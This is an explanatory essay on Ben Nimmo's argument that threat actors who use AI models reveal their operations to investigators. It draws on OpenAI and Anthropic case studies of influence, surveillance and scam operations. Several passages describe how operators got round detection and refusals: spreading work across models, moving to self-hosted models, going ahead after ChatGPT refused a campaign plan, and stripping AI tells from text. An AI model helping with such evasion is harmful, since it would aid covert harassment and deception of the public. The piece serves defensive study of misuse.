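# Ben Nimmo's argument that using AI exposes threat actors to investigators

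## The argument and the position of AI companies

Ben Nimmo is the principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which looks for people who use ChatGPT and the company's other models to deceive, defraud, hack or repress. He argues that such people, whom investigators call threat actors, expose themselves to investigators by using AI. They give a model their drafts, code and plans, and the company that runs the model can examine material they never meant to publish. Much of his evidence comes from covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

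Nimmo studied medieval languages and then worked as a journalist in Eastern Europe, where he first encountered Russian influence activity in the early 2000s, as he told the CNN anchor Jim Sciutto in OpenAI's recorded conversation *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). He became an open-source investigator, working only from publicly available material, and co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. He later led investigations at Graphika, which analyses online networks, and threat intelligence at Meta. He started at OpenAI in February 2024, according to The Washington Post's *This threat hunter chases U.S. foes exploiting AI to sway the election* (2024).

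His team looks for misuse that the model's own refusals don't stop. Training can teach a model to refuse requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, but whether a request for a political tweet is harmful depends on who makes it and why. At an event that OpenAI (2026) held in June, Nimmo compared a voter who asks ChatGPT for a tweet backing a candidate with a person tied to Chinese law enforcement who asks for almost the same tweet and has a fake account post it. The tweet's wording does little to distinguish the two users, so the team looks at the language of the prompts, the time of day they arrive and whatever else the user tells the model.

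The argument that using AI exposes operators has five parts, which Nimmo and his colleagues put forward at different times:

1. Operators fit AI into work they already do, so their prompts show several stages of that work.
2. AI companies see a phase of an operation that email providers and social networks do not.
3. An account that does several jobs can tie together activity that looks unrelated from outside.
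4. Every extra service an operator uses adds another team that can catch the operator.
5. What an AI company learns is worth most when the company passes it on.

### The middle of the chain

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) introduced the idea that AI companies see a distinct phase of an operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says it has disrupted 20-plus foreign influence networks in past year* attributes the passage to Nimmo and Michael Flossman, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. They described a sequence in which the operator first obtains internet access, email addresses and social media accounts. The operator then uses a model for tasks such as drafting an article or debugging code, and finally releases the finished posts or malware through websites, social networks and other channels.

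Nimmo and Flossman called the companies that supply the first stage of an operation "upstream" and the platforms that carry the finished product "downstream". They placed AI companies in an intermediate position between the two. By the time someone opens ChatGPT to write a fake news article, an email provider has usually had the chance to notice that person, but the article has not yet reached the platforms that would distribute it.

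The order is less strict in practice. An operation that OpenAI named A2Z, which focused on Azerbaijan and its neighbours, used ChatGPT to write biographies for social media accounts, and a spam network named Bet Bot used AI-generated profile pictures. Both tasks are part of setting up accounts. A social network also registers an account before it carries any posts, so it is involved at both the start and the end of the sequence. The scheme describes what each company tends to see more accurately than it describes the order of events.

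Nimmo and Flossman argued that this position helps only if the AI company has built the means to detect and investigate abuse, a condition that OpenAI's October 2024 report repeats several times. Prompts from an influence operation are mixed in with a vast number of ordinary ones. In one case from the same report, SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based hacking group, was asking ChatGPT about software vulnerabilities while it sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI already had evidence of the group's ChatGPT use, but it found the accounts only after an outside tip about the emails led it to examine the infrastructure behind them.

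OpenAI also adapted the format of its case studies to what it can see. Investigators of influence operations commonly use Graphika's ABC framework, which describes an operation by its actor, its behavior and its content. OpenAI changed the last heading to "completions", the text or other output that a model returns to a prompt. For a social network, content is whatever an operator posted, while completions also include sales pitches, code fixes and staff reviews that no audience would see.

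### From one phase to the whole workflow

Such documents fit poorly into a scheme in which AI use comes just before publication, and the next major report made a broader argument. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which Nimmo wrote with Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley, describes the "unique vantage point" of AI companies. The four had repeatedly seen operators use a model for several tasks at once, from debugging code to writing material for publication. The October report had stressed a particular phase of an operation, but they now claimed that AI companies could see across its breadth, and they kept the condition about detection and investigation.

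At the press briefing for that report, Nimmo said that threat actors "sometimes give us a glimpse" of their activity elsewhere on the internet through the way they use OpenAI's models, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). This wording is more modest than "unique vantage point" and seems closer to what the cases support.

Nimmo's account of how operators adopt AI helps explain why a request for help with one task can reveal others. He told Sciutto in October 2025 that he had seen "evolution rather than revolution", with operators adding AI to their existing workflow rather than rebuilding the work around it. A group that used to write its own posts in bad English now asks ChatGPT to write them, but still runs the same fake social media accounts from the same fake email addresses. In an interview with EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project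 that tracks disinformation, he added that a convincing article reaches no one without a distribution network. Prompts therefore tend to include details of the existing operation, such as the persona, the target, the website or the boss who wants a report.

OpenAI's reports have a selection effect, because the company can describe only the operators who used its models and that it caught. A group that had reorganised itself around AI running on its own computers would not appear in them. The finding of "evolution" therefore applies to customers of commercial AI services and is less certain for influence operations in general.

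The clearest link from a single account concerns Iran. In early 2025 OpenAI reported banning five ChatGPT accounts that wrote for known Iranian influence operations. Two of these operations, which public reporting had treated as separate, were STORM-2035, Microsoft's name for a group running websites in several languages, and the International Union of Virtual Media, which Reuters exposed in 2018. One of the five accounts had written French texts for a STORM-2035 website and English articles for a website of the Union. OpenAI concluded only that there was a possible relationship "at least on the operator level", since one person may have worked for both. OpenAI also used its own models to compare the account's generated text with the published version and judged the published version very likely a rewrite, so part of the match depends on a judgement of similarity.

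A later case began with only AI-generated social media posts. In August 2026, OpenAI described how investigating them led it to a much larger Russian operation built around the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work. The rest of the operation took place outside ChatGPT.

### More services, more investigators

Nimmo made the argument most pointedly at the June 2026 event. He recalled that Chinese operations had long been notorious for clumsy English, and that language models seemed to offer a fix. But the operators had not considered that by using another company's service they were "showing up on the radar of another investigative team". The transcript labels the speaker only as "Speaker 1" at this point, but he is identifiable as Nimmo because he names Zhang as his colleague and retells a story Nimmo had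 told Sciutto, about a supposedly American video whose title mentioned "the boat of presidential rule". He added that quite a few of the operations OpenAI had exposed had not been publicly reported before, but he gave no figure.

Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that he had seen a similar reversal in 2019, when operators began using an early image-generating technique to make faces for fake accounts. This worried investigators at first because they could no longer trace a stolen photograph to its owner. Then they noticed that the eyes sat in the same place in every generated face, and a colleague built a tool to find such pictures in bulk. The comparison supports Nimmo's general point that concealment leaves new traces, but anyone can see a fault in a picture, while only the company that receives prompts can see them.

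Better support comes from an operation that OpenAI banned in mid-2024. Nimmo told Sciutto that its social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, then resumed with text that no longer came from OpenAI's models. Some months later Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it had also caught and banned the operation. OpenAI could not see where the operators went next.

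Nimmo's argument is weaker when threat actors use several AI services. Each extra service adds a team of investigators, but it can leave every team with a smaller share of the evidence. The Chinese operators in the case that OpenAI called Peer Review referred to several models besides ChatGPT, and Nimmo wondered at the February 2025 briefing whether they "wanted to break up their signal", Axios reported. If one of those models runs on the operators' own machines, it adds no new team. By October 2025 Nimmo was saying that, because operators move between models, sometimes somebody "shines a flashlight for a moment" on a set of activity, which is much less than continuous surveillance.

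The claim about sharing rests on the idea that investigators with a partial view of an operation can learn from others who see different parts of it. The February 2025 report calls sharing a "force multiplier" and lists as recipients upstream providers such as hosting companies, downstream platforms such as social networks, and open-source researchers. OpenAI also receives information from others, and a lead from Meta had recently led it to a group of scam accounts.

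### Sponsored Discontent

One case in that report, which OpenAI named Sponsored Discontent, illustrates most of the argument. The accounts prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China, and asked for two quite different kinds of output.

One product was short comments, mostly in English, attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School. The operator typically gave ChatGPT one of her tweets or videos and asked for a reply. Accounts posing as people from the United States or India then posted the results on X. The other was long news articles in Spanish about American failings such as homelessness, drug use and political violence. The operator made these by asking ChatGPT to translate and expand publicly available Chinese articles. News websites in Latin America, most of them in Peru, often published the articles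 on the day ChatGPT produced them.

The two products met only at ChatGPT:

| Observer | What it could see | What it could not see from its own service |
|---|---|---|
| X | Hostile comments about Cai Xia, the fake profiles that posted them, and those accounts' login records | The Spanish articles |
| A Latin American newspaper | A submitted article, the byline, in some cases the name of a Chinese company, and any payment | The comments on X and the prompts behind the article |
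| OpenAI | Requests for both products, the Chinese source texts, the working hours, and a request to translate references to a news organisation's receipts | How many people read the articles, and whether money changed hands |

The entries for X and the newspaper are inferred from what the operator sent to each, because OpenAI's report covers only its own evidence and what its investigators found on the open web. The investigators found one article on the Peruvian site Wapa labeled "patrocinado" (sponsored). Together with the receipts, the label suggests that the operator paid for at least some of the space.

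According to the February 2025 report, investigators who saw only the comments might have concluded that Spamouflage, a large Chinese network, was probably responsible. Nimmo discovered the network in 2019 and named it from "spam" and "camouflage" because its accounts followed each political post with four or five about food or scenery to hide it. The accounts trolled Chinese dissidents on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, and short comments from fake accounts against a Chinese dissident fit that pattern closely. In 2023 Meta called Spamouflage the largest covert influence operation it had ever disrupted and linked it to Chinese law enforcement, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

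OpenAI had never before observed a Chinese operation placing long articles in mainstream Latin American outlets, so it gave the activity behind the Spanish articles its own name. Spamouflage's operators could still have been responsible, having taken on new work, but the case shows how a single account can stop investigators from assigning a case to a known operation too quickly. Nimmo told the briefing that without seeing the operators' use of AI, his team "would not have been able to make the connection" between tweets and articles. This is convincing about his own team, but it is harder to say whether X or a persistent outside researcher could have made the connection another way, perhaps through the company named in some bylines.

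OpenAI listed 19 of the articles by headline, from eight outlets, and rated the operation on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo devised the scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to grade how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts, from Category 1 (lowest) to Category 6 (highest). A Category 2 operation may be active on several platforms without any sign that real people took up its content, while a Category 4 operation has reached mainstream media. OpenAI gave Sponsored Discontent a 4 for the articles because the news sites have a wide readership, although the comments about Cai Xia drew hardly any response. OpenAI said that it could not independently establish how many people engaged with the articles.

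Most operations that OpenAI has reported score 1 or 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) described an Iranian operation rated 4 and a Russian one rated 5 as the first high-impact campaigns the company had disclosed. However, Sponsored Discontent had received a 4 twenty months earlier.

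## Operators who wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT

The receipts in Sponsored Discontent were a small piece of office work that passed through ChatGPT. Other operators have given it whole internal documents, written for themselves or their bosses. Those behind Peer Review wanted help with a performance review, and the accounts in Data Center Bandwagon, a case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), had ChatGPT generate and polish work reports. Such documents give Nimmo's argument some of its best support, but they are harder to trust than posts, because anyone can check whether a post appeared, while a report to a boss is a person's account of their own work.

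### A performance review that matched the posts

In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably Chinese, that it named Sneer Review. The operators used ChatGPT for two workstreams. In the larger one, they generated short comments in bulk, mainly in English and Chinese with a few in Urdu, and posted most of them on TikTok and X. Typically one account posted a comment and others replied to it, apparently to make the discussion look spontaneous. The disguise was careless, with a Korean-named TikTok account commenting in Urdu and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commenting in English.

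The operation's name comes from its attack on Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of hostile comments about the game, then a long article claiming it had faced a widespread backlash. They also targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, with a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film. They wrote comments both for and against the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

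The second workstream consisted of internal documents. One was an essay, in the style of an official public security paper, on how members of China's security organisations should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. The other was a performance review describing how the operators had set up and run the operation, including timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, down to logging in to each account and checking its activity. OpenAI found that the posting it observed "closely mirrored" these procedures.

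The match is good evidence that the review described real work. However, OpenAI detected the accounts through their bulk posting and saw the internal documents while investigating them, so the review seems to have helped OpenAI understand an operation it was already investigating. The review also didn't establish who employed the operators. One user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this. If anything, the essay suggests that the employer was the police.

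The operation appeared to reach a fair number of people. Two TikTok videos received a combined 25,000 likes, and tweets from the main account typically had about 10,000 views. One Reddit post received 44 upvotes, although two others were blocked or removed. OpenAI distrusts these figures because the operators produced much of the engagement themselves. It counted 220 comments generated for the Baloch video, while TikTok displayed 199 under it, so ChatGPT probably wrote most of the visible comments. The operators may also have faked likes and views. One of their Facebook videos had more than 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments.

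OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, if the engagement was real. Any internal report that quoted the engagement totals would have the same uncertainty, even if its author was honest. Nimmo told reporters that the operations in the June 2025 report had generally not gained engagement by using AI, and that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes", according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH.

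In another case from that month, Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to write pitches for a covert campaign supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The pitches mentioned five TikTok channels created for it, and OpenAI found all five.

### A refused plan that came back as a status report

The most detailed internal documents so far came from one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked in February 2026 to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to help edit periodic status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against foreign targets and critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad.

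In mid-October 2025 the user asked for something else, a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user proposed six lines of work:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her stance on immigrants, partly through complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents
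- creating online pressure over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- stirring up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report. The report followed the plan's outline but left out Inner Mongolia, and it claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* judged it likely that the group had used a different model to prepare the campaign.

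The refusal denied the operators some help but did not stop them. OpenAI learned what happened next because someone asked ChatGPT to edit a report about it. The posts its investigators later found did not appear to come from the company's models, so this case extends Nimmo's argument to operators who produce their propaganda elsewhere and use ChatGPT only for internal reports.

The report also included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators could search for. They found it in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, when many of the accounts posting it were also new. It appeared beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the damage American tariffs were doing to Japanese farming. In November a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions for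 the same video. Unrelated people are unlikely to have coined such an awkward phrase in the same few weeks.

Other reports from the account described earlier campaigns, several of which had left traces:

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found outside ChatGPT | What remained unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Operators built a website called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" with sensitive personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site whose logo carried that exact phrase, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024 | How much pressure it put on the dissidents |
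| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian | A Voice of America report that such material had spread in August 2023, and an X account that posted an obituary that month | Who ran the X account |
| Operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies | A restriction on his account, and imitation accounts that appeared in searches for his name | Whether anyone filed the complaints, or whether they caused the restriction |
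| Operators created fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names before the dissidents could join | Five accounts imitating Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches imitating two other people | Who created them |

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The website and the false reports of Jie's death were public knowledge by 2024, so a person could have written about them without having taken part. The Takaichi hashtag is harder to explain that way because hardly anyone had seen it. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI identified had more than four views by late November, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108.

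One X account strengthens the connection between the campaigns. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a tweet by the dissident known as Teacher Li. The replies insulted him and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, and the ChatGPT user had described attacks on both.

The evidence for the operation's scale is much weaker. In one draft the user wrote that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China. OpenAI inferred that the operation had at least hundreds of staff. The user also described a playbook of over 100 tactics and thousands of accounts, many of them fake, posting on more than 300 foreign platforms. Teams in the province had reportedly tried locally run models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not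 confirm this. Nobody outside the operation has counted the staff, and CyberScoop noted that the evidence comes from only one ChatGPT account.

Some of the most serious claims concern events that leave little public trace. The user wrote that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's statements had broken the law. In another report, a Chinese official described sending a social media company forged documents from a US county court in the hope of getting content removed. The official admitted that the attempt had not been carried through.

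### A scam's daily list of victims

The same February 2026 report contains more practical internal documents. A scam that OpenAI named Date Bait, very likely run from Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill", and blocked the victim after receiving it.

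The scammers also used ChatGPT to help run their office. It generated daily reports that listed each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to them and a "kill" value in rupiah, which was the scammers' estimate of how much they could extract at the end. They also used it to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". Some users even identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

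A supervisor needs a usable list to assign victims to workers, so there is less reason to invent entries than in a report meant to impress a distant superior. Workers whose performance is tracked may still inflate their prospects. A "kill" value is also a forecast, so the total would be what the scammers hoped to take, which could be far more than they received.

OpenAI wrote that the scammers' inputs suggested they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but that it could not verify either figure. Yet it opened the case study by saying the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", which sounds firmer than the evidence allows. OpenAI had better corroboration for False Witness, another scam in the report, in which fake law firms offered to recover money people had lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm had publicly warned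 about that scam.

### A Russian front and its reports to superiors

By October 2026, one of OpenAI's cases consisted mainly of internal reporting. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation, Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, that both used ChatGPT to draft internal reports. The Russian operators mainly wrote to an unknown superior about their work in Latin America, where they tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

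Their reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators appear to have run it through an invented manager, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the local employees seem to have done their research in good faith. Lautman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research.

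Those articles were largely genuine and gave readers and investigators little reason to suspect Russian control. The internal reports, however, discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire. Johnson reported that these discussions led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the centre and were not merely its employees or observers. This may be the strongest example of what internal documents can add to an investigation.

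The operators' boldest claim was that in May 2026 they had posed as the regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators wrote that some schools held the events and sent back photographs.

Journalists' work supports part of this account. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The press coverage shows that an event took place and that news of it spread. The evidence that the fake email caused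 it is still mostly the operators' word, although the schools could presumably confirm or refute this.

For other claims, OpenAI had evidence from both the operators' ChatGPT use and the material that appeared online. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. During protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned in a fake recording that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this, and Johnson cites the denial as one of the outside reactions to the campaign.

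OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Other claims are harder to interpret. According to Lautman, the operators claimed responsibility for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Earlier reporting had linked both to Politology, a network that grew out of the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators may have worked for Politology, or they may have taken credit for its successes. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but a rival could have done the same. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both sets of activity. Such claims can therefore complicate attribution as well as estimates of impact.

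In the Iranian case, the published articles matter more than the internal reports. Operators who seemed to be working for hire used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The earliest article OpenAI identified dates from July 2025. NPR noted that NBC News had found at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists at one outlet, Middle East Monitor. This confirms that the operators could place articles but gives little indication of how many people read them. Antoniuk reported that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while Johnson noted that the stories often drew few comments or social media reactions. A contractor would have an obvious reason to cite the follower count when reporting to a client.

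### How far exaggeration weakens the evidence

Staff who report to a boss have reasons to overstate their results, and contractors have a further reason if they want to be hired again. The most reliable claims are about public actions, such as the Takaichi hashtag, the account routines in Sneer Review and the school event in Peru, because investigators could compare them with material the operators did not control. Claims about staff numbers, scam income, offline intimidation and the effect on dissidents rest largely or wholly on the operators' word.

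Plans and sales pitches deserve even less trust. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, asked ChatGPT to edit and translate proposals for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not identify any activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

The Chinese status reports contain admissions that a boastful employee might have left out. The user recorded that within days, platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi. In another update, they wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures make it harder to dismiss the reports as attempts to impress the boss, though a unit that wanted more money or staff might also have had reason to report difficulties.

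OpenAI has acknowledged in each of the main cases that the operators' claims may be unreliable. Bot Mutiny quotes it as writing that the Dark Clark operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". OpenAI still rated the operation Category 5, and NPR says it ranked as the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found because it drew a public response from a political figure, which the operators could not have made up. In the Chinese case, OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all the user's claims, since some would require evidence that only social media platforms hold and others concerned events offline.

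This answer is good on impact, because OpenAI based its judgements on views, press coverage and official reactions. It is less complete on the size of the Chinese effort, which OpenAI's summary describes as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad, which makes a large organisation plausible but cannot confirm 300 operators in one province.

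Although the Russian operators falsely claimed credit in their reports, OpenAI still learned from the reports about their front organisation, its staff and their methods. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI to do less work, as many people do, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

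## Operators who described their surveillance tools

Several users in China have described surveillance tools to ChatGPT, giving OpenAI detailed accounts of what they wanted to build. OpenAI had very few ways to check these accounts. A covert influence operation has to publish something, so investigators who read its internal reports can look for the posts. But a tool for watching dissidents may run on a police server and never produce anything an outsider could find.

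### The Qianyue sales pitches

Peer Review, the February 2025 case in which operators wanted help with a performance review, was mainly about a surveillance product. The accounts prompted ChatGPT in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours, and the volume and variety of their requests suggested that people were typing them by hand. The name Peer Review refers to the network's work promoting and reviewing surveillance tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025).

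The operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They wrote that the tool would take in posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and pick out conversations about Chinese politics and society. They were especially interested in calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The findings were intended for the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in Germany, Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

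If true, those claims describe a tool already in use. But OpenAI could not verify them, and naming embassies as existing customers would help a vendor sell the tool. The same accounts also asked ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots of English-language documents, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. These requests are partly consistent with the claims, since someone in the network was evidently following such protests, but a person can collect screenshots without any AI tool.

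A separate account in the cluster asked ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared to run the monitoring tool. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, and called it through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. ChatGPT was helping to repair a tool that would use a different model for its analysis. The debugging request is better evidence than the pitch because it suggests that somebody was trying to make the program work. OpenAI still could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed it.

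The same account debugged code apparently meant for analysing malware, and referred to Alibaba's Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model. It also generated what looked like an end-of-year performance review, whose author claimed to have produced phishing emails for clients in China. OpenAI saw no sign that AI had been involved in the emails. Nobody could have inferred this claim from the tool's code, but the review did not identify the clients, so it gave other investigators little to follow up.

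OpenAI wrote that assessing the impact would require help from others, including "operators of any open-source models". An operator could help if the tool used a model hosted by a cooperative company. If the code ran as written, however, the group itself probably operated the model. Meta, which released Llama, does not receive the prompts of people who run it on their own machines.

### A proposal to track Uyghurs' travel

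In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, likely connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people the user called Uyghur-related and high-risk, without defining either term. The user asked only for a general proposal, so OpenAI did not learn what technology they had in mind or whether any government body has used such a system.

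Another user in the same report asked for promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan six large platforms for what the user described as extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI presented this case as similar to the Qianyue pitch of eight months earlier, but did not claim that the same people were behind both. Again, the user did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring.

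In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation with Sciutto, Nimmo called the Uyghur proposal a "very rare snapshot" of what somebody appeared to be planning to do with a different model. He guessed that the user might have been in a rush, or unsure of their own writing. He said OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had developed or deployed the tool.

Nimmo also argued that if users are still drawing up project plans, "they haven't got it yet". This is a reasonable reading of one office's proposal but a weaker conclusion about the Chinese state, since another agency may already have a similar system. His comments to CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, support this caution. He said the Communist Party had long been surveilling its population and was now wondering whether AI could make it a little better at this.

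OpenAI added that the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutional adoption. The proposal is therefore evidence of what one person wanted to build, and perhaps of what they expected their superiors to approve. It identifies the target group and the data the system would need, but it cannot show that anyone used the system to follow a traveller.

In both cases OpenAI could see the planning, but the execution would happen elsewhere. An investigation can still succeed in such cases. Stop News, a Russian influence operation, also planned its videos with ChatGPT and made them with another company's model. Its operators split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each. OpenAI could not tell which other model they used, but it found a finished video on TikTok whose images matched the prompts. An AI company's intermediate position helps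 much less when the product never reaches a public platform, because its investigators then have only the plan.

### From ChatGPT to Claude

Nimmo told Sciutto that operators were "hopping around between different AI models", using ChatGPT for one part of a job and another company's model for the next. Some were also forced to switch. He described, without naming it, the operation whose accounts went silent for about ten weeks after a ban and which Anthropic later exposed. His dates match those of A2Z, the operation that often praised Azerbaijan, and OpenAI's October 2025 report linked the operation Anthropic exposed to the actor behind A2Z.

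A2Z depended heavily on AI. Its operators used it to manage fake personas, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages, according to OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024). OpenAI identified around 150 accounts on X and Facebook. After it banned the operators in early June 2024, those accounts stopped posting and stayed inactive throughout the election periods in the European Union, the United Kingdom and France. Some resumed in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but they had not come from OpenAI's models. Nimmo later simplified this slightly, saying that the operation came back with content from elsewhere.

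Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation with over 100 accounts on the same two platforms. Claude wrote replies for the accounts and decided whether each should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic did not mention A2Z, but OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed reporting enabled it to connect A2Z to this operation.

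The two campaigns had similar content, which supports the link. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the accounts Anthropic found had promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and discussed energy security with European audiences. A2Z had presented the Emirates as a stable place to invest and Azerbaijan as an energy supplier to Europe. But OpenAI linked the two only to "the same actor", so a contractor may have been running different campaigns for different clients.

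More than ten months passed between OpenAI's ban and Anthropic's announcement. It is unclear when the operators began using Claude, or whether they tried other models first. Nimmo's argument that another service means another team of investigators proved correct, but the operators had months to work in between.

### Locally run models

If the A2Z operators had set up a model on their own machines, there would have been no second company to catch them. Wehner (2026), in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, develops this objection for hacking. Wehner considers the logs of AI companies the clearest and most granular evidence of how attackers use AI, but points out that they completely miss models that attackers host themselves. Attackers will probably leave the hosted services, Wehner argues, if any one of three things happens:

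- models that anyone can download become roughly as cost-effective
- safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive to run attacks
- attackers find that they can carry out most attacks without the most capable models.

The third condition may already hold for a lot of influence and surveillance work. Insulting a dissident or sorting comments by topic does not require a leading model, and the Qianyue code included the name of a small one. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the Chinese police reports edited with ChatGPT also referred to locally run models. Operators who could manage without ChatGPT or Claude may still use them for convenience, better foreign-language writing or help with code.

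If this is right, the people AI companies catch may be disproportionately careless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. Another user mentioned working for the Chinese state as an information security officer. More disciplined operators would presumably not reveal such things, and the published cases don't show how many of them there are.

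One of Nimmo's replies is that "whenever you're trying to hide a signal, you're creating another one by mistake". His example was threat actors who removed the long dashes that many people associate with AI writing and left garbled sentences, which gave investigators another clue. He acknowledged that clues stop working over time. The phrase "as an AI language model" was very good for finding fake accounts for a few months around the end of 2023, until it became a joke that real people repeated. His point is convincing for text that reaches the public but weak for a monitoring tool on a closed network, because no outsider reads the output.

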